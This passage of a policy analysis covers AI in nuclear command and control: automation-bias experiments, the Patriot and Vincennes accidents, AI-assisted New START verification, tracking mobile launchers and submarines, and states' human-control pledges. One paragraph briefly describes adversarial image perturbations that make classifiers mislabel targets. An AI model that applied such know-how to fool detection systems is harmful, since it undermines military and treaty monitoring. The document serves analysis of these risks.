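If each of the four conditions held in 90 percent of alarms, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 66 percent (0.9⁴). In a real crisis they would probably fail together, because an attack with little warning leaves less time, may destroy the sensors whose data could show that the software is wrong, and makes refusal more frightening.

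### What experiments on automation bias found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way.

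Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer is not in itself a mistake. In five practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

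The participants deferred to people as well as machines. When the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, they changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm. A president may likewise defer to a confident recommendation from STRATCOM's commander, whether or not software helped produce it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test, taken by 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

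| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row better measures how well people resist bad advice, because the row above it appears, from its number of trials, to include cases where the AI was right. On either measure, the cadets made this error about half as often.

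Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but they could not adjust for every difference between people who choose West Point and people who don't. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did, when most people had not yet used AI chatbots.

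The paper's evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker than it looks. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so participants would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The paper probably counted many participants as rejecting advice when they had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

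These results may not apply to nuclear warning. The adviser in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas warning software might be right every day for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a danger when the machine raises no alarm.

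*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

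Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest a way to judge how much protection a human check provides. They borrow the event tree, a method from nuclear power regulation that starts with a fault and multiplies the probabilities that each safeguard fails. Their example of a safety target is to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year.

Suppose warning software produces false threat data once every ten years. To meet the target, the safeguards together would have to stop all but one in a million of these errors. A reviewer who accepts wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, as the cadets did, reduces the risk by a factor of 12, so the other safeguards would have to reduce it by a further factor of about 83,000. Identifying aircraft in a survey is a poor stand-in for judging a missile warning, but even with a reviewer ten times as reliable, the other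 safeguards would still have to reduce the risk by a factor of about 8,300.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such calculations account poorly for human and organisational failures, and that governments may be unable to estimate the total risk with confidence. The rates would also be almost impossible to confirm by observation. The method is still useful because it requires anyone who relies on a human check to state how often that check would fail.

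### The Patriot accidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, missiles from the American Patriot air-defence system hit friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to both accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

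Horowitz gives the Patriot accidents as an example of automation bias, because people had false confidence in the identification system. This is only part of the explanation, since a crew that uses the settings its organisation prefers is not necessarily showing a personal bias. Kahn and colleagues also draw this distinction, and place the fault with senior commanders if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The Patriot crews supervised the system, but it was also a main source of information about the aircraft it misidentified, and normal practice favoured accepting its result.

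The Patriot case is most relevant to the teams in warning centres who, like Patriot crews, have a few minutes or less to judge objects on a screen under procedures that others wrote. An American president who waits can still retaliate with submarines, whereas a Patriot crew that wrongly holds its fire may be dead moments later. The president can also refuse a recommendation without breaking any rule. But Patriot crews worked with their equipment regularly, while a president depends on others to explain what the sensors have detected and how far to trust them.

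People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Human review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Let e be the share of the machine's results that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct results that reviewers wrongly overturn. Review helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. Suppose the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, and reviewers correct 90 percent of its errors but overturn 1 percent of its correct results. The total error rate then rises from 1 percent to 1.09 percent.

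For nuclear launch, however, acting on a false alarm is worse than dismissing a real warning if the country has a second-strike capability. The leader can still retaliate after a missed warning, but cannot call back missiles that have been launched. A human veto over launch can therefore be worth having even if people judge warnings less accurately than software does. This argument is weaker for a state whose forces might not survive a first strike.

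### The case for AI as an aid

Horowitz argues that if software recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think and would feel less pressure to act on a false warning. This claim concerns detection software, which engineers can test against real missile launches. Earlier detection could help, but on Blair's timeline it would give leaders a few more minutes at most. Horowitz also says that researchers lack the empirical evidence to judge how AI will affect strategic stability.

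Faster software also does not necessarily give people more time to review its results. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. Many officers shared this work, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, but it does suggest that commanders used the faster software at least partly to strike more targets. A warning centre does not have targets to strike, but a government could still use faster processing to justify employing fewer watch officers, a risk that Horowitz raises himself.

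The claim that AI could expose false alarms has better support, because software could quickly make the kind of comparison that showed the 1979 and 1980 alarms were false. Horowitz adds that trusting such software too little would also be dangerous, because officers might ignore good evidence that an alarm was false.

In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) reviews several hopeful proposals, including more reliable threat detection, AI support for crisis diplomacy and simulations that train leaders. She objects that they all rely on ideal conditions, such as transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. The objection is strong for diplomacy, which needs a rival's cooperation. It is weaker for software that compares a country's own sensors, since this requires no trust between governments. Leaders would use simulations before a crisis, without its time pressure, but they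 would learn whatever the designers believed about nuclear war.

Supporters of AI also point out that people are flawed decision-makers. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or poorly trained people make fatal mistakes in war. AI Frontiers says that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and then had time to discard them. These are good reasons to distrust hurried human judgement, but a hurried person would also have to judge the machine's advice. If leaders do tend to fix on the first idea they hear, that idea will often come from a system that makes recommendations within seconds.

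The most ambitious claim is that AI can help forecast an adversary's reactions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) rejects letting AI choose military actions but wants it to forecast how China would respond to different American strikes. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan, China, with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several.

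Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. He offers no evidence that it can, and such evidence would be extremely hard to get. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a nuclear response was below 10 percent, planners would need about 29 comparable attacks on a nuclear power, none of which drew a nuclear response. A model could still help planners by listing reactions they had overlooked, since they could examine each suggestion themselves. The model's probability estimates are more dangerous, because a commander has no way to check them and may treat them as measurements.

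AI Frontiers argues instead that the main danger lies in human decisions. It contends that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice blindly. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. In its view, AI raises the risk of war by fuelling arms races, spreading false information and enabling weapons that leave leaders less time.

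This is a persuasive argument against the fear that leaders will hand over launch authority, although secret projects might not appear in such requests. It is less reassuring about leaders' reliance on AI advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants with perfect practice scores changed 18 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice question wrong. Self-confidence seems to reduce deference to AI but not eliminate it. Confidence also does not protect a leader from a mistake in an intelligence assessment if he does not know that AI helped write it.

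### Design measures for human review

Designers can strengthen the human check, but each measure protects only some of the conditions that the check depends on.

| Measure | What it protects | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent displays | Separate information | Comparing data sources exposed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 | Fails if both displays share a fault |
| Stated uncertainty | Skill in judging the advice | Cadets relied less on advisers still in testing | Misleads if the stated confidence is wrong |
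| Training with wrong advice | Skill, and willingness to refuse | Studies of automation failures in training; indirect support from the cadets | Simulated alarms can enter live systems |
| Own judgement before advice | Independent thinking | Experiments used this order but did not test its effect | Takes time |
| Separation of warning from launch authorisation | Time and freedom to refuse | Historical reasoning, no experiment | Weak if forces must launch before impact |

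An independent display must bypass the software it checks, or it adds no information. The operator also needs to be able to work without the AI. Lin considers an application less risky if people can carry on competently when its AI component fails. This ability also makes them freer to reject the system's output, because officers who cannot do their job without a system are in a poor position to overrule it.

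If a system stated its uncertainty, officers could give weak results less weight. The cadets did respond to this kind of information. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Among comparable members of the public, the rates barely differed. But Kahn and colleagues varied the description independently of whether the advice was right, so trusting the supposedly better adviser did not make the cadets' answers more accurate. A warning system that reported "95 percent confidence" in an attack would create the same problem, because there have been too few real attacks to check the figure against.

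Training officers with deliberately wrong machine advice could teach them what a plausible error looks like and show them that their superiors expect them to reject such advice. Horowitz cites 2008 and 2016 studies of automation failures in training to support his view that militaries can train warning operators to avoid automation bias. The 1979 alarm is an obvious reason to run such training on equipment that isn't connected to the live warning network.

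People would be less likely to anchor on a machine's assessment if they were asked to record their own before seeing it. Officers in a warning centre could do this within seconds if they had separate data, and Petrov's superiors could have asked him to do it. A president could not usefully do the same, because he would have nothing to assess before the briefing.

Separating warning from launch authorisation means that an alarm cannot by itself release weapons, transfer authority or start a countdown to launch. Someone outside the warning system must take a further step, and if no one does, the weapons are not launched. American procedure formally has this separation, since only the president can order a launch. A policy of launching on warning weakens it, because the president must decide before the incoming missiles are due to arrive.

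Lin therefore argues that governments cannot judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering the forces it serves. He gives the example, without recommending it, of the United States giving up its silo-based missiles. A false warning would then put less pressure on the president to launch, whatever software had produced it. Waiting for the first detonations would also give the president more time than faster software could, but in a real attack the country might lose the missiles still in their silos.

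## AI detection in treaty monitoring and in war

A government that waits for the first detonations before retaliating needs weapons that will survive them. Mobile launchers and submarines can survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are. Software that finds launchers in satellite images could reduce that protection, but it could also help treaty partners count each other's forces.

Militaries already use AI detection. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the strategist Austin Long writes that machine learning helps the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency process more satellite images than people could handle alone. Much American targeting, nuclear and conventional, relies on those images. Long thinks this use of machine learning has caused no harm so far. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear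 stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a more specific American research effort, which trains algorithms to search images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is about to launch a missile.

A treaty inspector and a targeting officer could use the same detector. The inspector can take weeks to reach an answer and may have the other side's help, while the officer may have only minutes and face an opponent who is hiding.

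### When transparency supports stability

A country loses little by letting rivals count its missile silos, because silos can't move and rivals can usually find them. The count matters because a government that can't tell whether its rival has 300 missiles or 600 will be tempted to plan for 600. Fetter and Sankaran argue that better observation makes nuclear forces more predictable, which reduces the worst-case estimates that can start an arms race.

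Mobile launchers survive only while their location is uncertain. A rival that knows a state has 100 of them can use that number for planning, but could try to destroy them if it also knew where they all were at that moment. Transparency about numbers therefore tends to support stability, but revealing current locations can threaten the state's second-strike capability.

In practice, it is hard to provide one without some of the other. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a rival could threaten launchers without tracking them continuously. If it could see crews preparing to leave their base, it might think this was its last chance to strike the launchers there. The owner would then have a reason to disperse its launchers earlier in a crisis, which the rival could misread.

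### Remote inspection after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and opposes intrusive inspections. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists proposal, would keep the treaty's limits, resume data exchanges and replace the inspectors with satellites.

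Earlier treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Morić and Korda also want the parties to expose their weapons when a satellite passes. They call this "cooperative technical means".

| What the parties would check | Method | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a silo holds a missile | The host opens a silo that the other side has chosen | A decoy or cover inside the silo |
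| Number of mobile launchers | The host marks launchers and exposes them at their base | Launchers that never appear at the base |
| Number and location of bombers | AI counts aircraft in radar images, then an optical satellite reads codes painted on them | Small features, such as the 30-centimetre fins on nuclear-capable B-52s |
| Warheads on a missile | The host uncovers the front of a chosen missile | Whether each object is a warhead or a decoy |
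| Warheads in storage | AI looks for signs of traffic in repeated radar images | Movements of a few weapons |

Radar works at night and through cloud. Comparing the signals from two passes also shows small changes in the ground, so a truck can leave a detectable trace after it has gone. Morić and Korda suggest covering access roads with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, to make these traces clearer. Such cooperation makes the traces much easier for software to detect.

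The proposal is also meant to protect mobile launchers. A host could give all the launchers at one site the same simple marking, and remove or conceal it when they went on patrol. The other side could then count launchers at the base without being able to recognise them in the field. But showing the launchers at an agreed time would confirm that they were at the base, so the parties would probably want to suspend the procedure in a crisis.

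Some evidence suggests that monitoring without inspectors can work. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers, but both superpowers observed it until 1986 and checked each other mainly with satellites and other intelligence. In January 2025, long after inspections had stopped, the US government had high confidence that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above New START's limits.

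Large construction projects are especially hard to hide. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) recalls that open-source researchers found 320 new Chinese missile silos in 2021. The images showed that China was building silos, but not how many missiles it would put in them or how many warheads each missile would carry.

Remote checks could also be more frequent than visits, because they disturb a base less. Suppose 5 percent of a state's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared. Even if inspectors had used all 18 annual visits to count warheads, their chance of choosing at least one overloaded missile would have been 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 percent. Sixty remote checks would raise the chance to 95 percent, provided the host could not remove the extra warheads before the satellite arrived.

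Morić and Korda say in one place that the scheme could provide the same degree of transparency as New START, and in another that it would at first be less likely to detect cheating. These claims are inconsistent, and the more cautious one is easier to defend. Satellites could plausibly count launchers, but commercial ones may not be sharp enough to show whether an open silo is loaded. Military satellites probably are, since a classified photograph that Donald Trump posted in 2019 showed that some American ones can resolve details of about 10 centimetres. No satellite could establish that an object on a missile contained nuclear material, so remote checks could set only an upper limit on the number of warheads.

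### Searching a million images

Suppose analysts divide satellite images of a region into 1,000,000 tiles, and 100 of them contain a launcher. The software detects 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other tiles. It finds 95 launchers, misses five and produces about 1,000 false detections (0.001 × 999,900). Only about 9 percent of the flagged tiles contain a launcher, because launchers are so rare in the images. The same base-rate problem can make most missile alarms false.

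This would be an excellent result for a treaty inspector. At one minute per tile, an analyst could check the 1,095 flagged tiles in about 18 hours, whereas checking all one million would take nearly two years without a break. An attacker could not rely on an 18-hour check, because the launchers might have moved by then. Without a check, the attacker would have to aim at all 1,095 flagged tiles to hit 95 launchers.

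A real search could produce a worse ratio. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software could generate about 100 false targets for every true one even if it mistook only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers. That error rate is a tenth of the one in the example, but the estimate implies about a million trucks, buses and other vehicles for each launcher.

A second search would probably find most of the five missed launchers if passing clouds had hidden them, but repeating the search would not help if they were in tunnels or under a type of camouflage that the software always overlooked. In that case, an inspector who found 95 launchers every month could become increasingly confident in the wrong total.

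The example also assumes that error rates stay the same outside the laboratory. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment in which they changed. Developers trained target-recognition software on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When testers switched to data showing several missiles from almost directly above, the software was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent.

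The account comes from a 2021 news report about one experimental program, so the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to current software. The gap between 25 and 90 percent is more worrying than either number, because users relying on the software's reported confidence would not have known it was failing.

An enemy could cause such failures deliberately. Researchers have made classifiers mislabel images by changing the images too slightly for a person to notice. Other classifiers often mislabel the same altered images, and attackers can create them without knowing how the target software works. Researchers have also found ways around many of the proposed defences. But a change that works on a digital image may not work on a truck photographed from orbit. Fetter and Sankaran note that neither attackers nor defenders have found a method that always succeeds.

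Treaty partners could avoid many of these problems by agreeing on markings and viewing conditions, and by testing the software on launchers whose location both sides know. Morić and Korda illustrate their method with radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, in which an algorithm detected and classified aircraft and helicopters. Either government would need error rates from many bases, in different seasons and with different aircraft, before it relied on such counts.

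However, cooperation would produce pictures of launchers whose identity the owner had confirmed, which would be ideal training data for targeting software. The Federation of American Scientists lists support for verification among the lower-risk uses of AI, but it wants barriers to stop such tools from moving into more dangerous roles without a new review. A treaty could ban the use of its data for targeting, but neither side could easily check that the other had complied.

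### From a detection to a violation

A missile launcher that software correctly identifies in a forest is not necessarily a treaty violation. New START did not require Russia to give notice when its mobile launchers left for patrol. A bomber at an undeclared base could also be legal, but its owner had to notify the other side if it stayed for more than 24 hours. A program with the dates and notifications could apply these rules, perhaps more consistently than a tired analyst.

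Other disputes are about what a treaty allows. Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers the United States put over the warheads of its Trident missiles because they worried that a missile might carry more than eight warheads. Better detection of the covers would not have settled whether they allowed a reliable count.

Judging a violation may also require estimating intent. A crane beside an open silo could be there for maintenance or to load an extra missile. Morić and Korda would look for an abnormal rate of such work over a long period, which software could measure well, but a technical fault in the missiles might also explain a high rate. Morić and Korda consider a refusal to cooperate or explain a better sign of cheating, and propose a consultative body, like New START's, where governments could ask for explanations.

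That body would need to treat most questions as routine. If software monitored 100 sites and gave a false alert on one day in 1,000 at each, it would produce about 36 false alerts a year. Two governments that wanted the agreement to last could work through these alerts, but a government that wanted to leave could use them to make regular accusations.

Even after a violation is established, the injured government has to make a political choice about how to respond. It could ask for a correction, publish the evidence, build up its own forces or withdraw. Commercial images make publication easier because they don't reveal what the government's spy satellites can see. Five extra launchers might be a reason to withdraw if they were the start of a rapid build-up, but not if the rest of the agreement still held back hundreds of warheads. Counting launchers does not settle whether to withdraw, and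 neither would consulting a language model whose advice on arms control depends heavily on the country it is advising.

### The chance of destroying every launcher

In war, an attacker trying to disarm its enemy has to find and destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons. Suppose the enemy has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a probability p of destroying each one, independently of the others. The expected number of surviving launchers is 100(1 − p), and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

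| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | about 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 37% |
| 0.9995 | 0.05 | about 95% |

Each probability combines four steps. The attacker must detect the launcher, recognise it and still know where it is when the weapon arrives, and the weapon must work. If each step succeeded 97 percent of the time, the attacker would destroy only 89 percent of the launchers. To destroy 99 percent, the attacker would need each step to succeed about 99.75 percent of the time.

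The calculation is misleading if the launchers either all survive or are all destroyed. If a tracking system works perfectly in nine wars out of ten and fails completely in the tenth, each launcher still has a 0.90 chance of destruction, and the expected number of survivors is still ten. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 percent to 90 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 survive.

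Real launchers would fall somewhere between these two cases. The same storm could hide many of them, and the same software fault could make the attacker overlook them all. Their alert level matters most. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at their bases in peacetime, where an attack without warning would catch them together. An attacker wouldn't need advanced AI to find them there. Dispersing them in a crisis would change the odds for every launcher at once.

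An attacker could not easily learn which case applied. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 trials without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that its chance of missing a launcher was below 1 percent. Even then, trials against separate launchers on clear days would not show how many it would miss if it targeted them all on one cloudy day.

### Movement, decoys and disguise

Satellites that pass often enough for treaty inspectors may be nearly useless to an attacker trying to track mobile launchers. One commercial constellation of 21 optical satellites passes over a given target an average of six times a day, or once every four hours. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so the satellites could observe it in daylight and clear weather. A mobile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 160 kilometres away by the next pass.

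The launcher can also move while the attacking missile is in flight. In 30 minutes it could travel 20 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. Roads and terrain would reduce that area, and another sensor might update the target during the flight. But the attacker would need those updates for all the launchers at about the same time.

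Over land, darkness or cloud blocks optical satellites' view of the ground about 70 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at once for less than 1 percent of 2021. Reliably tracking mobile launchers therefore requires radar.

Radar satellites used to be too expensive for continuous coverage. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 large ones would cost at least $66 billion to build and operate for 20 years, and it could have taken detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one. On those figures, 2,100 small satellites could match the older design for $10 billion to $21 billion, before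 launch and operating costs. The expense of surveillance is therefore becoming a weaker protection for mobile launchers, which will have to rely more on concealment.

Even a search that finds every launcher can be of little help to an attacker who can't tell launchers from decoys. If 100 launchers stood among 900 convincing decoys, an attacker with 300 warheads would expect to hit only 30 launchers, even if every warhead reached its target. Launchers can also be disguised as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same when loaded. Even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads.

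A defender may also save its best tricks for war, so that the attacker's software can't be trained on them beforehand. During the 1991 Gulf War, incoming Iraqi missiles broke up in flight, and the debris confused the American Patriot system. Engineers had to make eleven software changes before the system worked against these missiles. Fetter and Sankaran point out that nobody would have time for such corrections during a nuclear attack.

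### Why submarines are harder to track

Satellites can photograph trucks but not submarines deep underwater. Some writers suggest that radar could detect the surface waves a submarine makes. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine might raise waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar could detect only if the operator already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable surface wave.

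Putting sensors closer to the submarine is more promising than better processing, which cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. Steel hulls disturb the earth's magnetic field, but the effect falls with the cube of distance, so making a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive increases its range only tenfold. Conventional devices might detect a well-protected submarine at a few hundred metres, and the most sensitive existing type at a few kilometres, if engineers could separate the signal from much larger natural variations in the field.

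American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so continuous coverage would take nearly four million of them. Scanning the area once a day would take about 10,000 aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones operating constantly. AI could help coordinate such a fleet and interpret its data, but somebody would still have to build, power and maintain it.

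Tracking submarines is easier where they must pass through a narrow strait, or when a hunter has already found one and only has to follow it. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that anything but a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance, and the submarine could release large numbers of cheap magnetic decoys. Their area calculation applies to American submarines with long-range missiles. A country whose submarines must leave port through waters an enemy watches has less reason to feel safe.

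### How an unproven capability can drive an arms race

The Arms Control Association expects land-based mobile launchers to become vulnerable before submarines do, because swarms of reconnaissance drones and software that combines their data could soon make launchers easier to find. It suggests that if a state demonstrated this ability in a regional war or a well-publicised exercise, a nuclear power that depended on such launchers might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. The association does not cite a case in which this has happened.

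Better tracking of mobile launchers can create a very strong incentive to build more of them. If a government wants S launchers to survive and believes an attacker could destroy a share p of its force, it needs S/(1 − p) launchers. To keep 20, it needs 100 if it expects to lose 80 percent, 200 at 90 percent, and 1,000 at 98 percent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also argues that better tracking leads to arms races, because building up forces is one way to offset it.

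Launching on warning would be much cheaper than buying 900 more launchers, and a government could adopt it sooner. It would also increase the risk that the government launches in response to a false alarm. The state that developed the tracking software might then face a larger arsenal that is set to launch more quickly, even if the software would have failed in a war.

A state would struggle to prove that it couldn't track its rival's launchers. If it could track them, it would want to hide its methods so that the rival couldn't counter them. The rival therefore has to guess, and it could lose its deterrent if it underestimates the other side's tracking. In 2022 Russia and China jointly criticised the United States for combining global missile defence with precise non-nuclear weapons suited to disarming strikes. Better tracking would make both more threatening, although the complaint was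 not about AI.

Tracking could also cause alarm during a crisis. The Arms Control Association warns that drones deep inside another country's airspace might look like preparation for an attack, especially if the defender couldn't tell whether they carried weapons.

### Why deterrence may survive

An attacker that hopes to escape retaliation has to locate all of its rival's weapons, including submarines and mobile launchers, as the analyst Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez in an interview. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the attacker would face a 63 percent chance that at least one survived. One surviving missile could destroy a city, and the attacker's estimate of its odds would be untested.

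Fetter and Sankaran also judge that a determined and technologically advanced state can use countermeasures to offset threats to its nuclear forces, and that no state is likely to gain a lasting advantage. The same technologies can help the defender, for example by letting it replace a few vulnerable communication satellites with thousands of small ones. Tunnels and disguised vehicles would be less likely than extra warheads to alarm a rival, since they help weapons survive without adding to the number that could be used in a first strike.

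Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposing view, that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming attack possible. His argument relies on missile defence as well as tracking, because defences could try to stop any missiles that survived the attack. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and he gives each a 55 percent chance of success. If ten missiles with one warhead each survived, firing four interceptors at each would stop all ten about 66 percent of the time, assuming that interceptors fail independently and decoys don't divert them. If each missile carried three warheads, about ten of the 30 warheads would get through. Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs enough to allow thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space.

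That would be an enormous and visible project, and rivals would have years to respond with more missiles, decoys or other ways to deliver a weapon. A lasting advantage between the largest nuclear powers therefore seems unlikely. A temporary advantage is easier to imagine, if one side's tracking improved quickly and the other took several years to build tunnels or change how it moved its launchers.

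States with small arsenals have the most reason to worry. If a state has ten mobile launchers instead of 100, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is about 35 percent. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is 99 percent, the chance that none survives rises to about 90 percent. North Korea is a named target of the American research on finding missiles. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that Russia or China might help it fool the software. If North Korea's leaders doubted that such help would be enough, they would have a strong reason to build more launchers or plan to fire early.

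## Agreements to limit AI in nuclear decisions

A government that expects to lose its launchers in a first strike has a motive to let software fire them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but no treaty binds any of them to this. Some of their promises cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information that leads to it, where AI is more likely to be used.

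### What each state has promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the official statements. The table shows what the main ones cover.

| State | Main public commitment | Final decision | Information behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes | Yes |
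| United Kingdom | Human control of actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions (2022) | Yes | Yes, if critical |
| France | Same text as the United Kingdom, cited again in 2026 | Yes | Yes, if critical |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Yes | Unclear |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Yes | No |
| India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (2026) | Yes | No |
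| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Yes | Only through a 2024 summit text |
| Israel | None listed | – | – |
| North Korea | None listed | – | – |

The British and French wording comes from a paper that both countries and the United States submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The three governments promised human control over the "critical" steps before and after a decision, and assumed that a person makes the decision itself. But each government can decide which steps are critical. It could treat the automatic removal of radar clutter as routine, even though an error could hide a missile.

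Two months earlier, Britain had separately promised that human political control of its nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This does not rule out using AI in those systems.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The newer promise sounds stricter without the word "critical", but it also drops "all actions", so a single officer who passes on a machine's assessment might be enough to satisfy it.

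Congress adopted a narrower version in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which declared that US policy is for AI not to weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the forces carry out a president's nuclear orders. That requirement applies to what happens after the president has decided, so a president who ordered a launch because of a faulty machine assessment would not breach it, provided that people carried out the order.

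When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Rival nuclear powers rarely make joint statements like this, but it covers only the final decision. Either country could still let software detect an attack, classify it and recommend a response. In a white paper a year later, China added that people must bear "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. This wording refers to weapons, so it may not cover warning data.

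In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, Russia claims a decisive role for human judgement in the whole "field of nuclear weapons" (quoted from an unofficial machine translation), which could include warning and intelligence. But people can play the decisive role even when software runs most of the process. Russia could make the same claim about its Perimeter retaliation system if an officer in the bunker makes the final decision.

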